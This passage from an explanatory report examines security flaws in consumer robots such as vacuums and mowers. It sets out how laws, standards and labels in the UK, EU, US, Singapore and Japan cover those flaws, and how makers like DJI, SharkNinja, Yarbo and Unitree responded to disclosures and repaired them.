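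Defenders can use the same tools and have some advantages. A maker can examine its own server code before release, and it can use the best closed models months before similar open-weight models are available to everyone. AISI describes this gap as time to prepare. That time helps only if the maker looks for flaws and repairs them, and only about half of the robot flaws in the Robotic Hacking Community's database have a confirmed fix.

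This argument is persuasive for botnets but weaker for attackers who do not want money. Carlini and colleagues limit their formula to criminals seeking money, and mention curiosity, ideology and spying as other motives. Whoever shouted insults through the Ecovacs vacuums had no known way to profit from it. The main obstacles for such people may have been the skill and time an attack required, and AI reduces both.

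## Security laws, standards and labels for connected products

DJI sold the Romo robot vacuum in Europe with several security certificates, yet one customer's credential could access thousands of other customers' robots. Most of the rules in force in December 2026 cover the robot itself, but the flaws that exposed whole fleets were on the makers' servers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will cover many of those servers starting in December 2027.

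### How assurance works

Product security rules start from a standard, a list of requirements such as "no two robots may share a password". Somebody then checks the product against the list, and a regulator or label programme enforces the result, for example by fining the maker or refusing it a label. The rules do little if nobody checks the products, and they don't protect anything the standard leaves out, such as a robot's cloud services, however careful the testing.

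The cheapest check is self-declaration, in which the maker assesses its own product and signs a statement. In its *Statements of Compliance for UK*, Ecovacs declares under its "sole responsibility" that its DN2G floor-cleaning robot meets British law. The declaration relies on four of the 68 provisions in a European standard. A false declaration is unlawful, but the law can be enforced only if somebody notices that the declaration is false.

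In independent testing, a laboratory examines the product and often the maker's procedures. TÜV SÜD's *TUEV SUED Cybersecurity Certified* describes a German certificate with three levels of scrutiny. The certificate lasts three years and includes annual factory inspections, which cover how the maker manages vulnerabilities. The first product TÜV SÜD assessed for it was a connected robot vacuum.

An independent test is better evidence than a declaration, but the maker usually pays for it and chooses which product to submit. The result also applies only to the product as tested. One Shark vacuum with older firmware had stricter cloud permissions than later ones, so a laboratory could have correctly passed it without showing that later robots were secure.

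### The European standard

The standard behind Ecovacs' declaration is ETSI EN 303 645, which the European standards body ETSI published in June 2020 and revised in 2024. It covers consumer devices that connect to a network, from light bulbs to robots. The 2020 version has 33 requirements and 35 recommendations on matters such as passwords, updates, stored keys, encrypted communication, personal data and a public way to report flaws.

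A separate ETSI document explains how to test a product. The maker first describes how the product meets each provision. The tester judges whether that design is adequate, then checks that the product matches the description.

The standard covers a device's interactions with the maker's online services but not the services themselves. A tester would therefore check that a robot encrypts its connection to the message broker and verifies the broker's identity, but not whether the broker then sends Ben's map to Alice.

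The standard is voluntary and carries no penalties, but several governments have built on it.

### The UK's three duties

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) regime has applied since 29 April 2024. It covers most consumer products that can connect to the internet or a network, including robot vacuums, mowers and toys, and exempts some that have their own rules, such as cars.

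A maker must give each unit its own password or let the user choose one. It must publish a contact for security reports and state when the sender can expect an acknowledgement and progress updates. It must also state the minimum period for which it will supply security updates, though the law does not set the length of that period.

None of this requires a maker to fix a flaw. SharkNinja took more than four months to fix the flaw tokay0 reported. That delay alone would not have breached the PSTI duties, as long as the company had published a contact and replied when it had promised to.

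CERT@VDE describes a secret in some Ecovacs products that an outsider could easily work out from the serial number. The UK password rules forbid passwords derived from serial numbers unless the maker uses a sound encryption method. But the rules don't count cryptographic keys as passwords, so they probably wouldn't have prohibited the shared Bluetooth keys in Ecovacs and Unitree robots either.

Makers declare their own compliance, and the Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the rules. It can stop sales, order recalls and fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Importers and retailers have duties too.

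Malwarebytes calls the UK law the world's first to ban default passwords on smart devices. California had a similar rule in 2020. Under that rule, each device that people can log in to from outside the home must have a unique password or make the user set a new one.

### Three sets of EU rules

Any robot with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth counts as radio equipment under EU law. Since 1 August 2025, new radio equipment that connects to the internet has had to protect personal data and avoid harming networks. If it handles money, it must also guard against fraud. The European standard EN 18031 has one part for each of these duties.

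A maker that follows EN 18031 in full can usually declare compliance itself. Otherwise, a notified body, which is an independent organisation approved by an EU country, must check the product. The European Commission does not treat following the standard as enough if the product lets its owner go without a password. National authorities can take unsafe products off the market, and each country sets its own penalties.

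EN 18031 goes well beyond the British duties, requiring access controls, secure updates and pre-installed keys that differ from unit to unit. Unitree's shared Bluetooth key became public seven weeks after the rules took effect. Robots already sold in Europe were exempt, but any new unit with that key would have been hard to reconcile with the standard. Like the ETSI standard, EN 18031 covers the equipment but not the maker's servers.

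The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) closes much of that gap. It covers almost all products with software that can connect to a device or network. It also covers their "remote data processing", meaning cloud services that the maker is responsible for and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. An example is a message broker that lets an owner start a robot vacuum from the office.

The CRA requires makers to assess the risks, control access, ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and fix flaws for at least five years unless people normally use the product for less time. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Malwarebytes mentions only the €15 million, but the percentage is higher for any company with turnover above €600 million.

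Under the CRA, most makers of robot vacuums and mowers will be able to assess their own products. The rules are stricter for "important" products, which include security cameras, baby monitors and internet-connected toys that talk or film. Makers of these products must use a notified body to assess the product unless they fully apply an approved standard. The category depends on the product's main function, so an internet-connected talking toy would fall into the stricter group, but a vacuum with a camera probably would not, even if its owner also uses it to watch a pet.

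Most of the CRA applies from 11 December 2027, and only to products that reach the market after that date or that the maker substantially changes. The reporting duty started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and covers older products too. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send more detail within 72.

That duty applies to malicious use, so a researcher's good-faith test does not trigger it. The Romo and Shark disclosures would probably not have required a report. The Ecovacs hijackings might have required one if the intruders exploited the weak PIN check rather than only using stolen passwords.

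The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, treats hacking as a cause of injury. The 2006 directive it replaces dealt mainly with accidents. Under the new regulation, connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard, and safety controls must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks by outsiders, to the degree the risk warrants. A mower that an intruder could drive onto someone would be hard to defend under this rule. The regulation excludes ordinary household appliances, so it will apply to robot mowers but generally not to robot vacuums. Most makers will still assess their own machines, and each country sets the penalties.

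### Labels in Singapore and Japan

Labels work through shoppers. A maker applies because it hopes to sell more, and the usual sanction is losing the label.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency started its labelling scheme for consumer devices in October 2020. The scheme has four levels. The first covers basics such as unique passwords and updates, and the second adds evidence that the maker considered security during development. Both rely on the maker's declaration. For the third level, a laboratory analyses the software, and for the fourth, it also tries to break into the device. A label lasts up to three years, as long as the maker keeps supplying updates. The scheme is voluntary except for Wi-Fi routers.

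Japan opened its four-level labeling scheme, JC-STAR, in March 2025. Manufacturers declare their own compliance for the lower two levels, and independent evaluators assess products for the upper two. The lowest level sets a common minimum for all kinds of connected products, and its label is valid for up to two years.

The levels show how closely a product has been checked, which a simple pass mark does not. But shoppers may not realise that one star means only the maker has checked the product.

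### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The United States has created a security label for connected products, but no products carry it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, set up the labelling programme in its order *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024). The label combines a shield-like logo, the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, with a QR code that links to a public registry. Under the order, an accredited laboratory tests the product before the maker applies to a private label administrator.

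The programme's scope is wider than the ETSI standard's. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* explains that a "product" includes the app and the backend if the device needs them for more than basic operation. The definition excludes outside components that the maker doesn't control. Shark's case would be borderline, because the broker was Amazon's but the faulty permission rules were SharkNinja's, so a laboratory should presumably check them.

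Progress on the FCC's Cyber Trust Mark has been slow. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reports that the FCC paused the programme in June 2025 because its lead administrator, the American testing company UL Solutions, had a joint venture with a Chinese firm and test sites in China. UL Solutions stepped down on 19 December. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) announced on 13 April that the ioXt Alliance, a non-profit, would replace it.

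By August the FCC had conditionally approved two more administrators, but this does not let them grant the label. According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026), they must first sign a trademark agreement and obtain accreditation for the programme. They have six months to do both after the FCC's standards and test procedures take effect.

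At the end of October those standards were still unsettled. The FCC had just asked for comments on other parts of the programme. *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (Geller, 2026) lists the topics, which include the label's design, checks on products after sale, and what should happen when an administrator withdraws, as UL Solutions had done.

The FCC's security bureau prefers that makers renew each Cyber Trust Mark certification every three years because threats change quickly, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). A committee of stakeholders wanted renewal every five years. The FCC is also considering more frequent checks for baby monitors, security cameras and products marketed to children. Comments are due by 23 December. Even three years is a long time now that AI agents speed up the search for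 flaws, so the checks between renewals may matter more than how often makers renew.

DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year* that FCC commissioner Olivia Trusty, who now leads the rollout, hopes to see labelled products in shops within a year. That schedule leaves little time for delays. If the standards took effect in March 2027, for instance, administrators would have until September to obtain accreditation, and some makers might still be waiting for a decision at Christmas.

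Makers may also hesitate to apply because, as Wiley points out, the FCC gave participants no "safe harbour", meaning protection from lawsuits. If a company displays the label and then suffers a breach, customers could cite the label against it in court.

| Rule | Who checks | Sanction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 303 645 | Maker or laboratory | None of its own | Available since 2020; voluntary |
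| UK PSTI | Maker | Up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue | In force since 29 April 2024 |
| EU radio equipment rules | Maker if it follows EN 18031 in full; otherwise a notified body | Each country sets its own | In force since 1 August 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Maker for most robots; a notified body for some toys and cameras | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover | Reporting duty since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
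| Machinery Regulation | Maker for most machines | Each country sets its own | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Singapore's label | Maker at levels 1 and 2; laboratory at levels 3 and 4 | Loss of the label | Open since October 2020; voluntary for robots |
| Japan's JC-STAR | Maker at levels 1 and 2; independent evaluator at levels 3 and 4 | Loss of the label | Open since March 2025; voluntary |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Accredited laboratory, then a label administrator | Loss of the label and possible FCC action | No labels yet; voluntary |

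### How the rules apply to known flaws

The next table compares four sets of requirements with five kinds of flaw that researchers have found in consumer robots. It assumes that the maker follows the requirements and that they applied when the robot went on sale. The table omits the US label because the FCC has not settled its security requirements.

| Flaw | ETSI EN 303 645 | UK PSTI | EN 18031 | Cyber Resilience Act |
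|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password (Yarbo) | Forbids it | Forbids it | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Missing cloud authorisation (Romo, Shark) | Leaves out the cloud service | No duty | Largely leaves out the cloud service | Requires access control, including in the maker's cloud |
| Open Bluetooth setup (Unitree) | Requires authentication for security settings | No duty | Requires access control, with some exceptions | Requires access control |
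| Unsigned updates (HOBOT) | Requires the device to verify updates | Requires only a stated update period | Requires secure updates | Requires secure updates |
| No channel for reports | Requires a public policy | Requires a public contact | No duty | Requires a policy and a contact |

The British duties ban the shared passwords that Mirai exploited but do little about other security mistakes. The ban was a sensible first step because a shared password is easy to define and easy for an inspector to find. A buyer can also prove a breach by buying two units and finding the same password on both.

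Missing authorisation is the most damaging flaw in the table, and only the CRA clearly covers it. The duty is also harder to check, because "control access" does not specify which topics a robot may read. A maker whose broker checks credentials, as DJI's did, can sincerely believe that it complies. A good test would register two robots to two accounts and try to reach one with the other's credential. This would cost little more than a second robot and would have exposed the Romo flaw and, with the right pair of models, the Shark flaw.

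The European standards require authentication for Bluetooth setup, but a robot with a weak check may appear to satisfy them. For example, before UniPwn, Unitree's robots checked for a fixed word, which a hurried assessor might have accepted as authentication.

### The certificates the robots held

When researchers found the Romo flaw in early 2026, the robot held at least three security certificates. DJI named them in its statement about the flaw, *Security and Continuous Improvement*. DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* describes what each one covered.

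| Certificate, all from 2025 | Issuer | What it covered, according to DJI |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 303 645 | TÜV SÜD | Core security measures, including no default passwords and secure updates |
| IoT Security Rating, Diamond level | UL Solutions | Attempts to break in and an examination of the program code |
| EU type examination under EN 18031 | TÜV Rheinland | Protection of networks and of personal data |

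DJI used three outside testers, including one for the EU rules, which often let a maker assess its own product. All three could have tested properly and still missed the flaw. Examining the robot's code does not reveal how the broker grants permissions, and neither the ETSI standard nor EN 18031 requires a tester to audit the broker.

A stranger obtained floor plans of other people's homes even though the robot had passed a type examination for the protection of personal data. A shopper would reasonably have expected the examination to prevent this, but the certificates supported only the claim that the robot itself met the listed requirements.

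In 2026 TÜV SÜD tried to break into a newer model, the Romo P2, and the DJI Home app. DJI says the testers found no critical, high or medium risks. A thorough test of the app would send requests to the server and could have revealed a missing permission check, but DJI's summary lists only the robot and the app as tested. Buyers would learn more if DJI said whether the testers had tried to reach one customer's robot from another customer's account.

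The hijackings of several Ecovacs X2 vacuums by strangers in May 2024 are weak evidence for or against certification, because it is unclear whether the X2 held any certificate at the time. Ecovacs (2025) announced UL's Diamond rating for its T80, X8 and X9 vacuums a year later, in June 2025. Ecovacs' *Security Certification and White Paper* also lists an ETSI EN 303 645 certificate, and says that Diamond marks the most comprehensive security in the industry.

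The X2 had a flaw that the ETSI standard was meant to prevent. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-52330* (2025) says that Ecovacs vacuums and mowers did not properly check the identity of the servers they contacted. An attacker intercepting the connection could read or change the traffic and possibly alter firmware updates. INCIBE lists the flaw's severity as 9.5 under the newest version of CVSS and 7.4 under an older one.

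### Whether makers comply and whether it helps

There is little direct evidence about robot makers' compliance. The most useful comes from South Korea, whose rules are not in the tables. Malwarebytes reports that the country's consumer watchdog tested robot vacuums from six brands in September 2025. Samsung and LG did well, while three Chinese models had serious flaws. One of them, Dreame's X50 Ultra, let an outsider turn on its camera.

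Several of these brands sell around the world and seem unlikely to build secure robots for Europe but insecure ones for South Korea. But the test covered few models, and a serious flaw does not always break the law. The Romo flaw, for example, would not have breached any of the three British duties.

Enforcement is also difficult. Malwarebytes doubts that regulators could collect a fine from a company in Shenzhen that ignores security warnings. Dreame did not answer when the US agency CISA asked about a different flaw that the researcher Dennis Giese had reported in Dreame's app.

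This doubt is fair for small makers that post robots directly to customers, but less convincing for large ones. Ecovacs' British declaration gives the address of a UK subsidiary in Essex, and a regulator can also act against importers and shops. A ban on sales would hurt a maker that depends on the European market, even if it never paid a fine.

The maximum fine matters less than the chance of receiving one. Suppose a maker with a turnover of €100 million must spend €500,000 a year on a proper security team. The CRA allows a fine of up to €15 million, so the team pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that fine by more than about 3.3 percentage points. If the fine were €1 million, the team would have to lower the chance by more than 50 points. If regulators rarely test robots, or settle for small fines, a company that thinks only about money will risk the fine.

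AI agents could make such testing cheaper. The tools that found default passwords on a mower could help a regulator examine dozens of models a year, with a specialist confirming the results. Self-declarations would then be more trustworthy, because the regulator would be more likely to catch false ones.

Even full compliance would take years to affect attack statistics, because old devices stay in use. Suppose people keep a connected device for five years and sales are steady. The UK's password rule has applied for about two years and seven months, so at best roughly half the devices in British homes would have been sold under it. Most of the devices in botnets are also in other countries. A rise or fall in attacks would therefore be poor evidence of whether the British law had worked.

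A better measure would be to buy the same kinds of robot every year and run the same tests on each one. If robots sold in the EU after December 2027 have fewer missing permission checks than those sold before, the CRA probably contributed. Testing similar robots sold in countries without such a law would help separate its effect from general improvement. But if makers sell the same product everywhere, robots in those countries would improve too, and the comparison would understate the law's effect.

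### Restrictions by country of origin

The United States has begun to restrict robots based on where they were made. The FCC keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. It added foreign-made drones on 22 December 2025 and consumer routers on 23 March 2026. On 28 July 2026 it added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" (FCC, 2026). A new model on the list cannot receive the radio approval it needs for sale.

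The FCC's definition covers much more than the humanoids and four-legged robots emphasised in its announcement. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that it includes a machine that moves on the ground, works at a distance from its operator, weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) with its dock, and has sensors, navigation or control software, and a reasonably fast network connection. That describes most robot vacuums and mowers. Schenck (2026), in *The FCC's foreign robot ban declares war on robotic vacuum cleaners*, reports that the FCC has confirmed that vacuums count. The definition excludes talking toys that weigh less than 2 kilograms, even if their security is poor.

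The restriction applies only to new models. According to an accompanying fact sheet from the FCC (2026), shops can keep selling models the agency had already approved, and owners can keep using theirs. The restriction also does not affect federal government purchases.

A maker can ask the Department of War for an exemption. The department weighs security risks, the supply chain and the applicant's commitment to manufacturing in the United States. According to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, only the Department of War can decide on exemptions for robots, though Cooley's summary also mentions the Department of Homeland Security.

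The argument for judging a robot by its country of origin is strongest for risks that testing cannot catch. A laboratory can examine today's firmware but not the update that the maker will send next year, which the robot would install because it carries the maker's signature. If a government could order the maker to spy on its customers, the maker could do so through an update, without exploiting a vulnerability. Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026) reports that analysts often cite a Chinese law from 2017 that requires companies to assist state intelligence. The agencies behind the listing also warned that foreign actors could watch Americans through robots or take control of the robots remotely.

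But where a robot is made doesn't reliably show who controls its updates. The rule applies "regardless of the nationality of origin", according to the FCC's fact sheet, so it covers an American company's robot built in Vietnam or a German one built in Germany. The rule also doesn't address ordinary mistakes. SharkNinja is an American company, and its cloud lacked much the same check as DJI's, with worse consequences.

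The South Korean test gives some support to suspicion of Chinese brands, since all three models with serious flaws were Chinese. But the test identified those models directly, so a rule based on test results could exclude them without also excluding Samsung and LG. Such a rule would not address malicious updates. To address those, a regulator would have to look at who holds the signing keys and who can command the servers, regardless of where the factory is.

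The same argument delayed the Cyber Trust Mark. Anne Neuberger, a cybersecurity adviser in the Biden White House, told Nextgov/FCW that the FCC could simply have required UL Solutions to test products outside China. Techdirt's *Brendan Carr's Baseless Xenophobia Derails New FCC 'Internet Of Things'* (2025), an opinion article, blames the investigation for derailing the programme. UL Solutions' Chinese joint venture was a legitimate reason for questions, but the immediate effect of the investigation was to leave Americans without any label for longer.

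The robot restriction could have the similar side effect of keeping older designs in shops for longer, because older models stay on sale while new foreign ones need an exemption. The 2024 rules also bar equipment on the Covered List from carrying the Cyber Trust Mark, so a new foreign-made vacuum would probably not qualify for the label even if it passed every test.

The FCC has issued a waiver that lets makers keep sending security fixes to already approved robots until at least 1 January 2029, according to Cooley. It has also begun to allow some hardware changes, and granted the first such waiver for a robot in October, according to Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*. If the FCC does not extend the waiver for updates, the maker of a robot vacuum bought in December 2026 could lose permission to update its firmware after about two years. The EU will generally require makers to support new products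 for at least five years.

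## How makers have responded and what gets repaired

A legal duty to supply updates protects an owner only if the maker accepts a report of a flaw, writes a repair and gets it to the robot. Makers' responses to reports have varied widely. In 2026 Unitree paid a researcher who reported flaws in its G1 humanoid, and started repairing them before he published. SharkNinja took 141 days to correct a permission rule on its own servers. Hypershell, which makes a powered exoskeleton, declined to take reports.

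### From a private report to a repair

A researcher who finds a flaw must first find someone at the company who will read the report. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre tried LinkedIn, GitHub and numerous email addresses to warn Unitree about UniPwn, the flaw in its Bluetooth setup. According to BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots*, Unitree created an email address for security reports only after two weeks of discussion, and then barely engaged with the findings. The article dates the researchers' first attempts to April 2025 in one place and to 14 May in another. The flaw was still unfixed when they published their findings on 20 September.

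Once a maker accepts a report, it should reproduce the flaw, work out which models and servers have it, and write and test a fix. Ideally the researcher then checks the fix before both sides publish. Researchers commonly allow 90 days for this, but makers may count differently. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, UBTECH aims to release patches within 90 days of its initial confirmation, so a slow confirmation postpones the deadline. KEENON Robotics, in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP)* (2026), written to comply with Australian rules, promises an acknowledgement within 48 hours and repairs "in a timely manner".

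Manufacturers can easily promise to acknowledge a vulnerability report because doing so requires no engineering. The researcher tokay0 reported the Shark flaw on 1 March 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, SharkNinja acknowledged the report on 12 March, said on 27 April that it was reviewing it, and on 3 July promised to finish by 10 July. It missed that date. Three messages in four months are hard to reconcile with SharkNinja's promise, in its policy, to send regular updates until it has resolved a flaw.

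tokay0 published on 13 July, and SharkNinja repaired its cloud a week later. Publication probably hurried the company, but its engineers may have been nearly finished, since it had already set a date.

### Why some fixes reach every robot and others do not

Owners did not have to do anything for the Shark repair. Every command sent from one vacuum to another went through Amazon's broker, so SharkNinja only had to replace the permission rule there. The new rule protects even a robot that had a flat battery when the rule changed, because the robot must go through the broker when it next connects.

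Cloud fixes can still be slow or incomplete. DJI's first patch for its Romo vacuums missed some servers. A narrower rule can also stop robots from working if it leaves out topics that their older firmware uses, so the maker has to test it against every firmware version still in use. This testing might explain part of SharkNinja's delay.

A firmware fix has to reach robots one at a time, and the maker has to prepare a version for each model. When Ecovacs repaired two flaws in its Wi-Fi encryption and update system, seven product lines needed five version numbers, according to CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*. Each robot has to be charged and online long enough to download the update, install it and restart. Yarbo says this takes its outdoor robots about 30 minutes. Makers often send updates in waves so that a faulty update does not disable the whole fleet. Yarbo's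 first wave went to 1,000 machines, about 9% of those Makris was tracking.

As an invented example, suppose that a maker still supports 90% of its robots, that 90% of those go online in the month after a release, and that 95% of those install the update correctly. After a month, about 77% of the robots would have the fix. In a fleet of 1.5 million, nearly 350,000 would still be open to attack, which is more devices than Mirai had during its best-known attacks. The share with the fix could be much lower for mowers, because many may be in storage when a fix is released in November and not receive it until spring.

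Some owners disconnect their robot because they have heard it is insecure, but a disconnected robot can't download the fix. Yarbo asked these owners to reconnect their robots briefly for the update, and told them that keeping the robots offline until then would not affect their warranty.

Replacing a shared password or key is harder still, because it needs changes on both the robots and the servers. If the servers reject the old credential immediately, every robot without the update loses its connection, but as long as they accept it, anyone who has stolen it can still get in. The maker has to set a date for switching it off and accept that some robots won't have the update by then.

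### What happened after each report

| Maker | Report to the maker | Repair | Type of fix | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI | Before 10 February 2026; DJI says it found the flaw in late January | 8 and 10 February 2026 | Cloud | A way around the camera PIN, still open in mid-February |
| SharkNinja | 1 March 2026 | 20 July 2026 | Cloud | Vacuums probably still run commands that the cloud sends them |
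| Yarbo | 12 April 2026 | In stages from May 2026 | Cloud, app and firmware | Removal of remote access unconfirmed |
| Unitree (UniPwn) | April or May 2025 | Unclear; still open on 7 October 2025 | Firmware | Robots with old firmware |
| Unitree (G1 EDU) | About May 2026 | Cloud check by 6 August 2026; firmware on 1 September | Cloud, then firmware | Laflamme has not checked the firmware fix |
| Energize Lab | Unknown | Not confirmed by the company | Needs a cloud fix | Unknown |
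| Ecovacs | December 2023 | Announced 19 November and 17 December 2024 | Firmware for Bluetooth; app and cloud for the camera PIN | Robots with old firmware |
| Hypershell | By March 2026 | None known | Needs firmware and cloud fixes | Motor commands open to anyone in Bluetooth range |

DJI and SharkNinja had made much the same mistake, so technical difficulty hardly explains why DJI took days or weeks to fix it and SharkNinja took almost five months. Publicity may explain the difference, because DJI had a journalist waiting with a live demonstration, while SharkNinja had only a private report until July. Similarly, Yarbo told Makris in April that his robot was secure, then conceded the main findings the day after he published.

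Publishing a flaw early also informs criminals. Makris published 25 days after first contacting Yarbo, far short of the usual 90. tokay0 waited 134 days and withheld the exploit code, which is easier to defend. In both cases, a few days of publicity achieved more than the weeks or months of private contact before it. But journalists mostly hear about disclosures that go badly. The Which? article *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed* covers a quieter example. The security lab Modux found that an attacker could drive a small home robot and use its camera, and the flaw was repaired.

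Unitree improved most between its two cases. Olivier Laflamme, who found the G1 flaws, called working with the company close to ideal, according to Paganini. Unitree paid him $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the one over the local network. Modern Robotics puts his total at $6,700, which may include payments for related reports. Even that is about $2,200 a month for the three months he spent on the robot, so the reward can hardly have been worth a specialist's time. But the payments show other researchers that the company will respond to them.

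Unitree sensibly added the missing ownership check to its cloud before it repaired the robots. The Hacker News reports that on 27 August, owners could still recover their own robot's key, and the robot still accepted some Bluetooth messages without pairing. Those flaws were in the firmware, which Unitree updated five days later.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to contact the makers of all three robots in their March 2026 study. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". IOActive (2026) cites this reply as evidence that makers' responses have not changed in nine years. That claim is fair to Hypershell but too broad for makers in general, given what Unitree did a few months later. Refusing reports leaves the flaws as easy to find as before, and the company may not learn of an attack until an injured customer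 reports it.

Owners can struggle to find out that a flaw has been fixed. Ecovacs listed corrected firmware for its shared Bluetooth key in November 2024. Two months later, GCVE's *ECOVACS lawnmowers and vacuums static BLE GATT encryption key* (2025) still listed all versions of "unspecified robots" as affected, so an owner who looked there would have concluded that no fix existed. By contrast, Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) also mentions a clear notice about two Eufy vacuums, the Omni C20 and X10 Pro Omni, whose owners only had to check for version 1.6.4 or later.

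### Whether Yarbo removed its remote access

Yarbo at first intended to keep the remote-access service that Makris had exposed. On 8 May it said in a statement that it had temporarily disabled the connections and would rebuild the service so that only authorised staff could use it, with the owner's permission and a record of each session. Malwarebytes praised the statement as unusually frank but objected that owners still could not opt out. TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers* reports that neither Makris nor Sean Hollister, the Verge journalist he had worked with, found the plan convincing.

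Kenneth Kohlmann, Yarbo's co-founder, then went further and promised to remove the service by default. The Verge Today's *Yarbo remove robot lawn mower backdoor* (2026) quotes him describing a script that would most likely sit unused on the robot. An owner who needed help could choose to run it, and it would install a temporary connection for one use.

Yarbo has since said that it revoked the shared credentials for the old service and disabled the connections on its servers. It later announced that each robot now had its own certificate and could exchange messages only with people authorized to use it. These changes came with firmware 3.13.11 and app version 3.18.6. Yarbo then said it had made the key improvements it had outlined. It did not say in any of these updates that it had removed the remote-access software from the robots or made it optional.

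Yarbo appears to have closed the old route, but it has not confirmed the promise that mattered most to its critics. Kohlmann said every robot would get its own root password, which Yarbo would not give to owners. This is good security, but it keeps owners and researchers from looking inside the robots to check Yarbo's claims.

An owner could still record the robot's traffic at the router for a few weeks. This would probably reveal a permanent remote-access connection, but not a dormant program or traffic over a separate mobile-data link. Yarbo could settle the question for one firmware version by giving Makris full access to a robot and letting him publish what he finds.

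### Keeping one stolen key from opening a fleet

Yarbo's new messaging system gives each robot its own key and limits that key to that robot. These are the two measures that matter most after an attacker has extracted a robot's key, and neither is enough alone. Shark vacuums already had separate certificates, but the broker let one certificate reach other robots. Hookii mowers all used the same login, so their broker could not tell them apart and could not have limited access to a single mower. Edwin Shuttleworth of Finite State, quoted by Rogerson, tells reviewers to check for both measures.

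Together, the two measures raise the cost of an attack per device. Under the broad rule, an attacker who bought one $300 vacuum could try to reach the 1.5 million Shark devices that tokay0 saw in one region, at a fiftieth of a cent per device. With a narrow rule, the $300 gives access only to the attacker's own vacuum.

A separate key for each robot also has to be hard to guess. Neato and Vorwerk gave their vacuums separate keys, but Ullrich and colleagues found weaknesses in how the robots generated them. If a factory calculated each key from the second in which it made the robot, for example, the key might look like a long random number, but a year has only about 31.5 million seconds, and a laptop could try them all. Yarbo wrote in May that it would derive device passwords from each robot's identity. This is sound if the calculation also uses a well-protected secret on Yarbo's servers,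 though anyone who stole that secret could calculate every password.

Makers can also sign updates to protect against forgeries. The maker signs with a private key that never leaves the company, and the robot needs only the matching public key to check the signature, so someone who takes the robot apart finds nothing that could sign a forged update. Encrypting updates does not give this protection, because the robot has to contain whatever it needs to decrypt them. NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* describes this weakness in Unitree's updates. With signing, the maker's private key remains a valuable target, because anyone who stole it could forge updates for the whole fleet.

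Makers should also close debug services, which engineers use during development and sometimes leave on. The AI agent in the March study found the Hookii mowers' shared login through one. Closing it would have made the login harder to obtain, but a patient attacker can often still read a robot's memory through its hardware. Shuttleworth says weak start-up and debug protections helped tokay0 extract the Shark certificate. The cloud should therefore be secure even if an attacker gets past these protections.

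A robot that works without the maker's cloud avoids the problem, because there is no server through which a stranger could reach every home. Tom's Hardware reports growing interest in such designs. Owners can't control these robots while away from home unless they set up a secure connection themselves, and the robots still need a way to get updates. For vacuums, an optional cloud connection seems the best compromise, since most can clean a floor without a server.

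### Robots that did well in tests

South Korea's 2025 test of six vacuum brands remains the most useful public comparison. Samsung and LG did well and three Chinese brands did badly. Malwarebytes does not describe the result for the sixth. The test shows that a company can sell a connected vacuum that passes where its competitors fail, but it is weaker evidence of why some brands did better. If three of the six brands were flawed at random, there would be a 20% chance that neither Samsung nor LG was among them. Both are also large electronics companies that make televisions and other connected products, so they may have more security staff than companies that mainly make vacuums. The results apply only to the firmware and servers of 2025.

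The older Shark vacuum with stricter permissions is a closer comparison, because the same company made it and only the permission rule differed. CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* suggests that the weaker rule came later. If so, SharkNinja already knew how to set permissions properly, and a routine test of each new model might have caught the mistake.

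Researchers eventually broke into the Neato and Vorwerk vacuums, but secure boot made this harder, whereas the Hookii mower's open debug service gave the AI agent root access immediately. Protection like secure boot makes a quick search with an AI agent less likely to succeed, although it does not make a robot impossible to break into.

### AI on the defending side

AI laboratories have begun to find flaws in software that robots share with other computers. Modern Robotics reports that Anthropic's Claude models found a hundred or more flaws in one part of Linux, which its maintainers are now repairing. Claude also found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design for security chips, and another in macOS. Both flaws now have patches.

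Most larger robots run Linux, but Linux repairs will be slow to reach them. A repair often goes first to the company that supplies the robot's processor, then to the robot maker, which must include it in an update. The Hookii mower ran Linux 5.10.110, from a series first released in 2020. The flaws being repaired also tend to help intruders who can already run programs on the machine, and on many robots those intruders already have root access.

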